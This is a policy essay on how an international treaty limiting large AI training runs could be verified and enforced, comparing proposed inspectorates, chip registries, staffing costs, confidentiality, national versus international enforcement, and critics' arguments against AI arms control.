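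Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not currently want such a treaty. They suggest building up to it in stages, starting with measures to increase transparency.

### Inspection without an accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an inspectorate that would not have to wait for one government to accuse another. Its main layer would be a monitoring network that collected power-grid data, chip export records, patterns of cloud use, and any data companies volunteered. In the second layer, international inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and others when a member asked or the data looked unusual. In the third, certain anomalies in computer use would automatically trigger a challenge inspection.

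This directly addresses the failure to use the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections. It depends on a trigger that can distinguish a forbidden training run from ordinary activity. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres that use more than 10 megawatts. If the trigger wrongly picked out 5 per cent of them in a year, inspectors would make between 17 and 66 unnecessary visits. That seems manageable, and a visit would be less insulting if inspectors often visited innocent sites. But the state could still refuse entry, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues do not say who would then judge or punish that state.

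Researchers from China, the United States and other countries have also started working together on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum in November, examines how governments could turn broad goals into claims that someone can check. A promise to develop AI responsibly is too vague to verify, so a government might instead state that a particular data centre ran no training above 10²⁴ FLOP in March, which is at least specific enough to test.

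Shih and colleagues discuss three kinds of verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, which they regard as complementary. They caution that some methods are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements the United States and China both accept will take more research and testing. They also consider how to develop verification tools that both countries trust. Joint development could matter a great deal, because Chinese officials would have little reason to trust readings from a meter that only Americans had built and tested.

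### Who would watch the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten compared the technical measures in eight proposals, including the MIRI draft and the work of Harack and colleagues. Seven of the eight include inspectors at data centres, and seven include a registry of chip locations. Only four set a ceiling on training compute, ranging from 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI draft to 10²⁷ in proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre.

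Proposed AI treaties divide the technical work into tracking new chips, preventing misuse of chips inspectors know about, and finding hidden ones. They do not discuss who should do each job, but the available methods limit who could.

New chips are easiest to count at the factory. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the special memory that AI chips need. A small international team could watch these plants if the host governments let it in. Taiwan's political status makes this harder, because China claims it and most countries do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA's agreement with Taiwan and the United States, under which the agency already inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants.

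At a known data centre, the operator has the best information, and a national regulator can demand it by law. International inspectors would need either a treaty right to enter or on-site equipment that they trusted.

Intelligence services would do most of the work of finding hidden data centres. A state can photograph another country by satellite without permission, but it needs access to that country's airspace to send an aircraft, and an electricity company's help to see customers' bills. That country's government controls the airspace and can usually influence the company. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all those below. Ten megawatts is enough to power about 10,000 H100 chips, and a cluster of 100 would fit inside a 12-metre shipping container.

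The proposals divide the work as follows.

| Proposal | Records | Inspection | Judgement | Response to a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trager and colleagues | National regulators; perhaps an international chip registry | National for companies; IAIO for regulators | National for companies; IAIO for countries | National penalties; trade bans by members |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Cloud companies and chip sellers, reporting to governments | AI safety institutes, private auditors, perhaps an international body | AI safety institutes | The developer's own government |
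| Belfield | National regulators; shared chip registry | National auditors; later the international agency | National regulators and the international agency | National penalties; members withhold chips |
| Scher and colleagues | International technical body | American, Chinese and other members' inspectors | The United States and China together | Sanctions, loss of chips, force |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | International monitoring network | International inspectorate | Not specified | Not specified |

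### One unreported training run

Suppose that a company in a member country, neither the United States nor China, secretly trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It has 10,000 H100s, and each performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, in line with the assumptions of Scher and colleagues. The run takes

time = 3 × 10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵) = 3 million seconds

or about 35 days. It passes 10²⁴ FLOP after 28 hours. Under the IAIO's rules, the company has broken the law by training without a licence. Under the MIRI draft, no licence could have made the run legal.

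Under the IAIO, if the company rents its chips from a local data centre, the operator can see that one customer has been using 10,000 chips day and night. The operator has to check the customer's licence and report the run, and the regulator can order the run stopped. The company might then lose its licence to train large models. All this could happen within days without any foreign government taking part, and an international procedure is unlikely to be faster.

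If the company owns the data centre, it is supposed to report itself. If it doesn't, the regulator would have to discover the run through an inspection, a tip or an unusual electricity bill. If the government secretly wants the company to succeed, the regulator may do nothing. The IAIO might learn of the run from another state's intelligence, or from its chip registry if members had agreed to create one. The trade bans would begin only after the IAIO had established that the country was not enforcing its rules and had withdrawn the certificate. The company would finish its model in five weeks, probably long before the bans began. The bans might persuade the government to act against the company, but the IAIO could not order anyone to delete the model.

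Under the MIRI draft, the company could not openly keep 10,000 chips at an unmonitored site. At a declared site, inspectors would have a good chance of noticing the training run early, because training a model creates much more traffic between chips than running a model does. The government would then have to halt the run and report it to the technical body.

The company might therefore use a hidden site. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips may be untraceable. The company needs 1 per cent of these untraceable chips. Its data centre draws about 10 megawatts, so satellites might barely detect it, unless someone has disguised the cooling equipment.

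If American analysts spotted the building on the tenth day, the United States would ask for an explanation, and the accused country would have five days to give one. The draft sets no deadline for the Council's decision. If Washington and Beijing took two days to agree on a challenge inspection, and the country took one more to open the site, inspectors would arrive on day 18. By then the run would have used about 15 times the permitted computation. During the wait, officials could search vehicles leaving the site, but the company might already have sent a copy of the half-trained model over the internet. The Council could then order the country to surrender the chips. If the country refused, it would face sanctions and perhaps an attack on the data centre.

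Both designs become much weaker if the company is American and has its government's quiet approval. The IAIO could withdraw the American certificate, but members would then have to give up American AI products, and a chip embargo would have little effect on the country whose companies design most of the world's AI chips. In the MIRI draft, Chinese inspectors might well detect the run if it took place at a declared American site. If the site were hidden, the United States could veto the challenge inspection and any later finding that it had broken the treaty.

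China would have only the information its own spies could gather and a clause allowing it to attack the data centre. The United States would have promised not to retaliate, but no Chinese government could safely rely on that promise. China would be more likely to leave the treaty or start a secret training run of its own than to attack.

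## Whether an international body could police an AI treaty alone

Suppose governments agreed to limit large training runs and left all oversight to an international inspectorate, which would license data centres, inspect them and punish companies. It might need too many inspectors, leak the secrets it learned, act too slowly, or lack the legal power to stop anyone. Lack of legal power is the hardest of these problems to solve. The others depend largely on how governments design the treaty, and national authorities face some of them too.

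### The number of inspectors

An AI treaty might cover 1,000 large data centres and 20 developers. Both numbers are assumptions, though the first is within Koopmanschap and Barten's range for data centres above 10 megawatts, not all of which train AI. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

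The most intensive method would be to keep two inspectors at every data centre day and night, as the Americans kept watch at Votkinsk. A year has 8,760 hours and one person works about 1,700 of them, so each site would need

2 × 8,760 ÷ 1,700 ≈ 10.3 inspectors

or about 10,300 for all 1,000 sites. The OPCW has about 100.

Visits every three months would take far fewer people. If four inspectors stayed for five days each time, each site would need 80 inspector-days a year. OPCW inspectors average about 35 days a year on missions, and at that rate the treaty body would need about 2,290 inspectors. But a company could start and finish a five-week training run between two visits, and inspectors would then have to find it in the records.

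With continuous remote monitoring, cameras, seals and meters for power and network traffic would send data to a control room. The body would need 52 analysts to keep ten on duty at all times, each watching 100 of the 1,000 sites. A team of three inspectors would still visit each site for three days once a year to count chips and check the equipment. If one site in 20 also needed a longer visit of 20 inspector-days, the visits would take 10,000 inspector-days a year, which would require 286 inspectors.

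| Method | Staff | Pay per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two inspectors always on site | 10,300 | $824 million to $1.34 billion |
| Four visits a year | 2,290 | $183–298 million |
| Remote monitoring and one visit a year | 340 | $27–44 million |

The equipment could easily cost more than the staff. If it cost $500,000 per site and had to be replaced every five years, it would add $100 million a year. Relying on equipment has plenty of precedent. In the Uppsala data, international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other.

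The estimate of 340 staff allows for too few false alarms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but only when nobody was trying to fool it. If such software classified each of the 1,000 sites once a day and was wrong 5 per cent of the time, it would make 50 mistakes a day. Analysts would have to resolve nearly all of them from other data, because even one 20-day visit for every hundred mistakes would mean more than 180 extra visits a year and about 100 more inspectors.

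Examining the developers takes scarcer skills. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, recently spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, mainly studying how fast the company's models were improving. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A treaty body would have more questions to answer, and would have to answer them again for each new model. Ten specialists per developer, or 200 in all, seems modest. They would cost $16–26 million a year at inspectors' pay, or $100–600 million at AI industry pay.

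Including remote monitoring and specialists on industry pay, the inspectorate would cost about $230 million to $740 million a year, before offices, travel and pensions. That is several times the OPCW's budget but small for the AI industry. A 10-megawatt data centre can power 10,000 H100 chips, which cost about $310 million at 2025 prices, so the inspectorate would cost less each year than the chips in three such data centres.

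An international body could find it harder to recruit engineers than to cover its costs. National regulators would have the same problem, because few governments pay their engineers $500,000 either, and 20 separate testing institutes would compete for the same people.

The workload argument is much stronger for small sites. The MIRI draft would require registration of every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. If a tenth of the world's roughly 20 million advanced chips were in clusters of 100, there would be 20,000 such clusters, and visiting each one for three days a year would take more than 5,000 inspectors. National authorities could license these clusters and keep the records, as they do for chemical plants, and international inspectors could check a random sample.

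### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

A developer's most valuable secrets include its training methods and its models' *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. Trager and colleagues fear that international inspectors might pass these on, deliberately or by accident, or that someone might hack the inspectors' files. In their example, a developer finds a method that makes computing ten times more efficient. If it explained the method to an international regulator, competitors and hostile governments might learn of it too. Trager and colleagues therefore want national regulators to act as a "firewall" that limits what reaches the international body.

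Some rules are hard for an international body to write if it cannot see developers' methods. To set a training threshold, for example, it needs to know how much developers can achieve with a given amount of computation. Trager and colleagues suggest estimating this from the computation used to train each model and the model's test scores, which would not reveal the methods. A state could also recommend a lower threshold without explaining why, though other governments might suspect it of trying to hold back their companies.

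A bigger weakness is that the firewall hides both the secrets and the evidence from other governments. If an American regulator reports that an American company is complying, Chinese officials have no way to check. Daley argues that access that reassures one state usually also reveals something valuable about the other. Better software may not help, because a program that can spot a violation in a data centre's records may also be able to work out how the company trains its models.

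Inspectors can do some checks without seeing any code, such as counting chips and installing cameras. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also suggest limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links to each other and a slow link to the outside, which would be enough to send text to users but too slow to train a large model together with other groups. Another of their methods is to re-run a sample of a data centre's declared work at a site that both countries trust. They admit that such a site would be hard to build because each country would have to be sure that the other had not bugged it.

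Cryptography may help with a different problem, checking that the model a company sells is the one that passed its safety tests. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a prototype, FlashProve, that lets a developer commit to a particular model and then prove mathematically that a given response came from it. Producing the proof takes 70 to 95 times as much computation as producing the response, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). If inspectors demanded proof for one response in a thousand, chosen at random afterwards, the developer would need about 7 to 10 per cent more computation. The proofs would not reveal a secret training run or a second model that the developer never mentioned.

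Much of the other technology is not ready. Ansari rated 20 hardware-based methods and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Regulators could already use cloud companies' billing records and data on electricity use, but chips that securely count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology, but a government worried about secrets would object most to those inspections. For the next several years, governments would have to accept some risk of leaks or some doubt about compliance.

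### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the company's own use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

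METR published its conclusion, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it said it wanted to keep out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to reveal whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

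Inside access did give METR information that the public lacked. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

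Some assessments are redacted less heavily. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study of whether AI agents might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from a few marked exceptions, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The subject may explain the difference, since competitors would gain more from data on how a company is speeding up its research than from data on whether its agents misbehave.

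The Anthropic assessment suggests that a small team can learn a great deal in less than three months if the developer cooperates. It is weaker evidence about inspection under a treaty, because Anthropic chose to let METR in. Other governments would also have to accept a conclusion without seeing most of the evidence for it, and Chinese officials would have little reason to rely on an American non-profit. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a Chinese expert might have drawn a different conclusion from it. An international team of inspectors could see all the evidence and publish only its findings and a list of what it had withheld. That might be more convincing than a report from a national regulator, but it would bring back the risk of leaks.

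### Release cycles and treaty procedures

AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, whereas the chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 still largely work. An FATF evaluation can take 18 months. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic's models would improve as much in that time as they used to in three years.

Treaty bodies are slowest when many governments have to agree. The IAEA's Board took three years to find Iran in non-compliance, and Trager and colleagues consider the Security Council too politicised for a field that moves as fast as AI. But governments can write quicker procedures. The rules on chemical weapons challenge inspections would get inspectors into a site within five days, though no government has ever used them. Founding a new organisation need not take years either. In late 1944, 52 governments negotiated the Chicago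 Convention on aviation in about a month. Those governments had a strong common interest in safe flights, but the United States and China may not have one in slowing down AI.

National rules can be slow too. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the Commission could not enforce the rules on models until August 2026. The Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP does not adjust automatically, while, according to Ansari, the computation used to train the largest models has doubled about every six months. If that trend has continued, the largest training runs have grown 32-fold in the two and a half years since mid-2024, and the threshold now covers many models far from the frontier.

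Governments can also drop national rules quickly. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report large training runs, and the next president revoked it 15 months later. A treaty is usually harder to abandon, though not impossible.

National authorities are most clearly faster when dealing with a company they already regulate. An official with the right powers can order a data centre to stop a training run the same afternoon. But some rules, such as thresholds and testing methods, need frequent revision and must be the same in every country. International technical staff could revise these at short notice if governments let them make changes first and voted on them later, as the MIRI draft would.

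### Searches, seizures and trials

Suppose international inspectors find a company near Paris training an unlicensed model. They can report the company, but they cannot arrest its managers or seize its servers. French law determines who may order the company to stop, when the police may search its offices, and what the prosecutor must prove in court. A treaty could oblige France to pass the necessary laws, but French officials would still have to enforce them.

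If a nuclear operator refuses entry, even Euratom needs national authorities to get its inspectors in. The International Criminal Court can try individuals for war crimes, but it has no police and relies on states to arrest suspects.

National powers matter more for AI because enforcement may have to be fast. The company could copy a half-trained model to another country in hours, so the police might need to seize servers or cut network connections the day the inspectors report. Prosecutors would also need evidence that a French court would accept. If the treaty's confidentiality rules stopped inspectors from handing over the company's logs, French investigators would have to collect the logs themselves, and by then someone might have deleted them. National investigators should therefore be able to preserve the records as soon as the inspectors suspect a breach.

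Whistleblowers need national law as well. Scher and Thiergart expect that whistleblower programmes and interviews would work well and could check many kinds of claim. But an engineer who tells an international body about a secret training run may be breaking an employment contract or an official secrets law. National law can protect the engineer from dismissal or prosecution in ordinary cases. But if the government itself is running the project, the engineer may have to flee abroad, as Vladimir Pasechnik did before describing the Soviet biological weapons programme.

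Daley outlines a US-China arrangement that accounts for these limits. National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and data centres to keep records that show any tampering. A secretariat run by both countries would compare reports based on those records with chip inventories and other data, and ask for access if something looked wrong. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and on its consequences. The secretariat would not need police powers over companies, but it would depend on both governments to honour the agreement.

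### When the national authority is the problem

A government may rely on its leading AI company for exports, tax revenue, jobs and military work, which gives its regulator good reason to be lenient. *AI needs trust*, an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says that a country with frontier laboratories might use an inspection to spy on its rivals. It suggests that countries without such laboratories, like Australia, would make better verifiers, but says Beijing is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral.

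A regulator can also come to serve the industry it oversees, which economists call *regulatory capture*. This can happen without bribery, because most people who understand frontier models work for developers, used to, or might like to, and the regulator may need a developer's help to do its job. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free access to Anthropic's models for much of its data analysis. The FAA lost track of what Boeing had changed in the 737 MAX despite decades of experience with airliners, and an AI regulator would start with much less experience.

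China's regulators have little independence from the Communist Party, so a regulator that found a favoured company in breach might be unable to act. Local officials might also obstruct enforcement. After 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting pollution and disabling air monitors, until Beijing sent inspectors who bypassed them. A province that had worked hard to attract an AI company would have a similar incentive to protect it. The reported order to CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations suggests that American testers are not independent either.

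A treaty that required regulators to be independent of their governments would probably exclude China. It would be more practical to require regulators to have competent staff and keep records that outsiders can check. China's nuclear regulator is part of the government, but the IAEA still inspects some of the country's civilian plants.

Many countries would also struggle to pay for a regulator. Even Australia's AI Safety Institute has only A$29.9 million for four years and no AI-specific regulation to support it. Australia has 160 data centres and another 90 in development. If the institute spent its whole budget on monitoring the existing ones, it would have about A$47,000 a year for each, less than one inspector's salary. Most of them may never train a large model, but someone would have to find out which ones could. International staff could do this for small countries, as Trager and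 colleagues propose.

None of this helps if a government is running the forbidden project or shielding it, and Scher and Thiergart assume that well-resourced states will be the main cheats. The national authority might have no power to enter a military building, so another state or an international body would have to do the checking. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that governments have tended not to demand challenge inspections when the suspect had a powerful patron, so inspectors would also need a routine right to visit important sites without waiting for a government to accuse anyone.

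### Who would carry the burden

Some critics fear that international inspection would burden poorer countries most. There is a precedent in the NPT, which largely exempts the nuclear powers from inspection. India considered the treaty discriminatory, refused to join, and built its own bomb.

The IAIO proposal could repeat this pattern, because the leading powers would inspect their own companies. Trager and colleagues also consider reserving seats on the organisation's board for the states most advanced in AI, as the IAEA does for those most advanced in nuclear technology. That might persuade the United States and China to join, but it would give the countries least advanced in AI less say in the rules.

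If every large data centre were open to inspection, most visits would go to the United States and China, which have most of the chips. The paperwork would be spread less fairly, because every member would need a law, a responsible office and a regular declaration, even if it had nothing to declare. That would be expensive for a small ministry. The treaty could pay for these offices from a common fund, as the Montreal Protocol does, and ask countries without large data centres for only a short declaration. It would also need to let a government contest a finding before other countries banned its products or cut off its supply of chips.

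### The case against AI arms control

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) think that a treaty would fail no matter who enforced it. Michaela Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They argue that American law would make American companies comply while the Communist Party made sure that Chinese companies did not, so a treaty would slow the United States and help China catch up.

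They also consider such a treaty impossible to verify, because the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could count. They would rather the United States and its allies deny China advanced chips, chip-making tools, cloud computing and skilled workers. They cite estimates that the West's control over these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years.

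Distrust of China is a good reason not to rely on Chinese regulators alone, but a weaker reason to reject inspections inside China. The United States wanted inspectors at the Votkinsk missile plant in 1987 because it did not trust the Soviet Union. Doubts about verification are a strong objection to rules on how people use a model, but a much weaker objection to limits on chips, which are physical objects.

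Their own policy, export controls, also requires someone to keep track of chips. They describe how Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and how at least 11 Chinese organisations sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. They admit that current enforcement has gaps. Still, export controls need less cooperation than a treaty does, because a government can refuse to sell chips without sending anyone into China.

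Scher and Thiergart accept part of this argument. They write that international cooperation might be unnecessary in the short term if the United States kept its lead through export controls and very strong security for model weights. American law would then have to restrain American developers, which it hardly does now. But chips that can securely count their own operations are five and a half to eight years from widespread use, by Ansari's figures. If governments waited to develop them until the West's control over chips had faded, they would have neither the leverage to get a treaty nor the equipment to verify it.

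The political objection is harder to answer. Daley points out that verification cannot create a common interest in restraint where none exists. If either the United States or China believes that a short lead in AI would bring lasting dominance, it has little reason to sign, however inspectors divide the work.

### Which level should do each task

If governments did agree on a treaty, the arguments above would favour a different division of work for each kind of breach.

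| Task | Breach by a firm | Breach by a government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed rules | International minimum standards; national regulations | International standards that no state can relax for itself |
| Licences and records | National authority | International chip registry, starting at the factories |
| Data | Operators and cloud companies report to the national authority | International meters and cameras; other states' intelligence |
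| Inspection | National inspectors, with international spot checks | International inspectors, or those of a rival state |
| Judgement | National regulator and courts | International inspectors on the facts; other governments on the breach |
| Response | National orders, seizures, fines and trials | Chip embargoes, trade bans and other action by states |

The main reasons to have national authorities handle breaches by firms are their legal power and speed. Secrecy is another, since most companies would rather open their files to their own government than to an international body. International spot checks guard against national regulators being captured by the firms they oversee. In a country without a capable regulator, international staff could take over the records, data and inspections, but the local courts would still have to punish the company.

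When a government may itself be breaking the treaty, its national authority's reports are useful only as claims for others to test. Claims about models are the most awkward to test, because the United States is unlikely to let Chinese engineers examine its best models freely, and China is unlikely to accept American test results on trust. The two could agree on the tests and run them on secure computers that execute only code both sides have approved. Scher and Thiergart warn that current chips may not be secure enough against a determined state. For now, therefore, a treaty could verify limits on chips and training runs more reliably than limits on capabilities.

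Inspectors will often not know at first whether a suspicious rise in power use comes from a company cheating its regulator or from a secret government project in the same building. The international checks therefore have to run all the time, because a cheating government would never ask for them. One solution is for each meter to send its readings to the national authority and the international body at the same time. The national authority could then stop a company immediately, and international inspectors would have the right to visit if the authority had not explained the readings within a few days.
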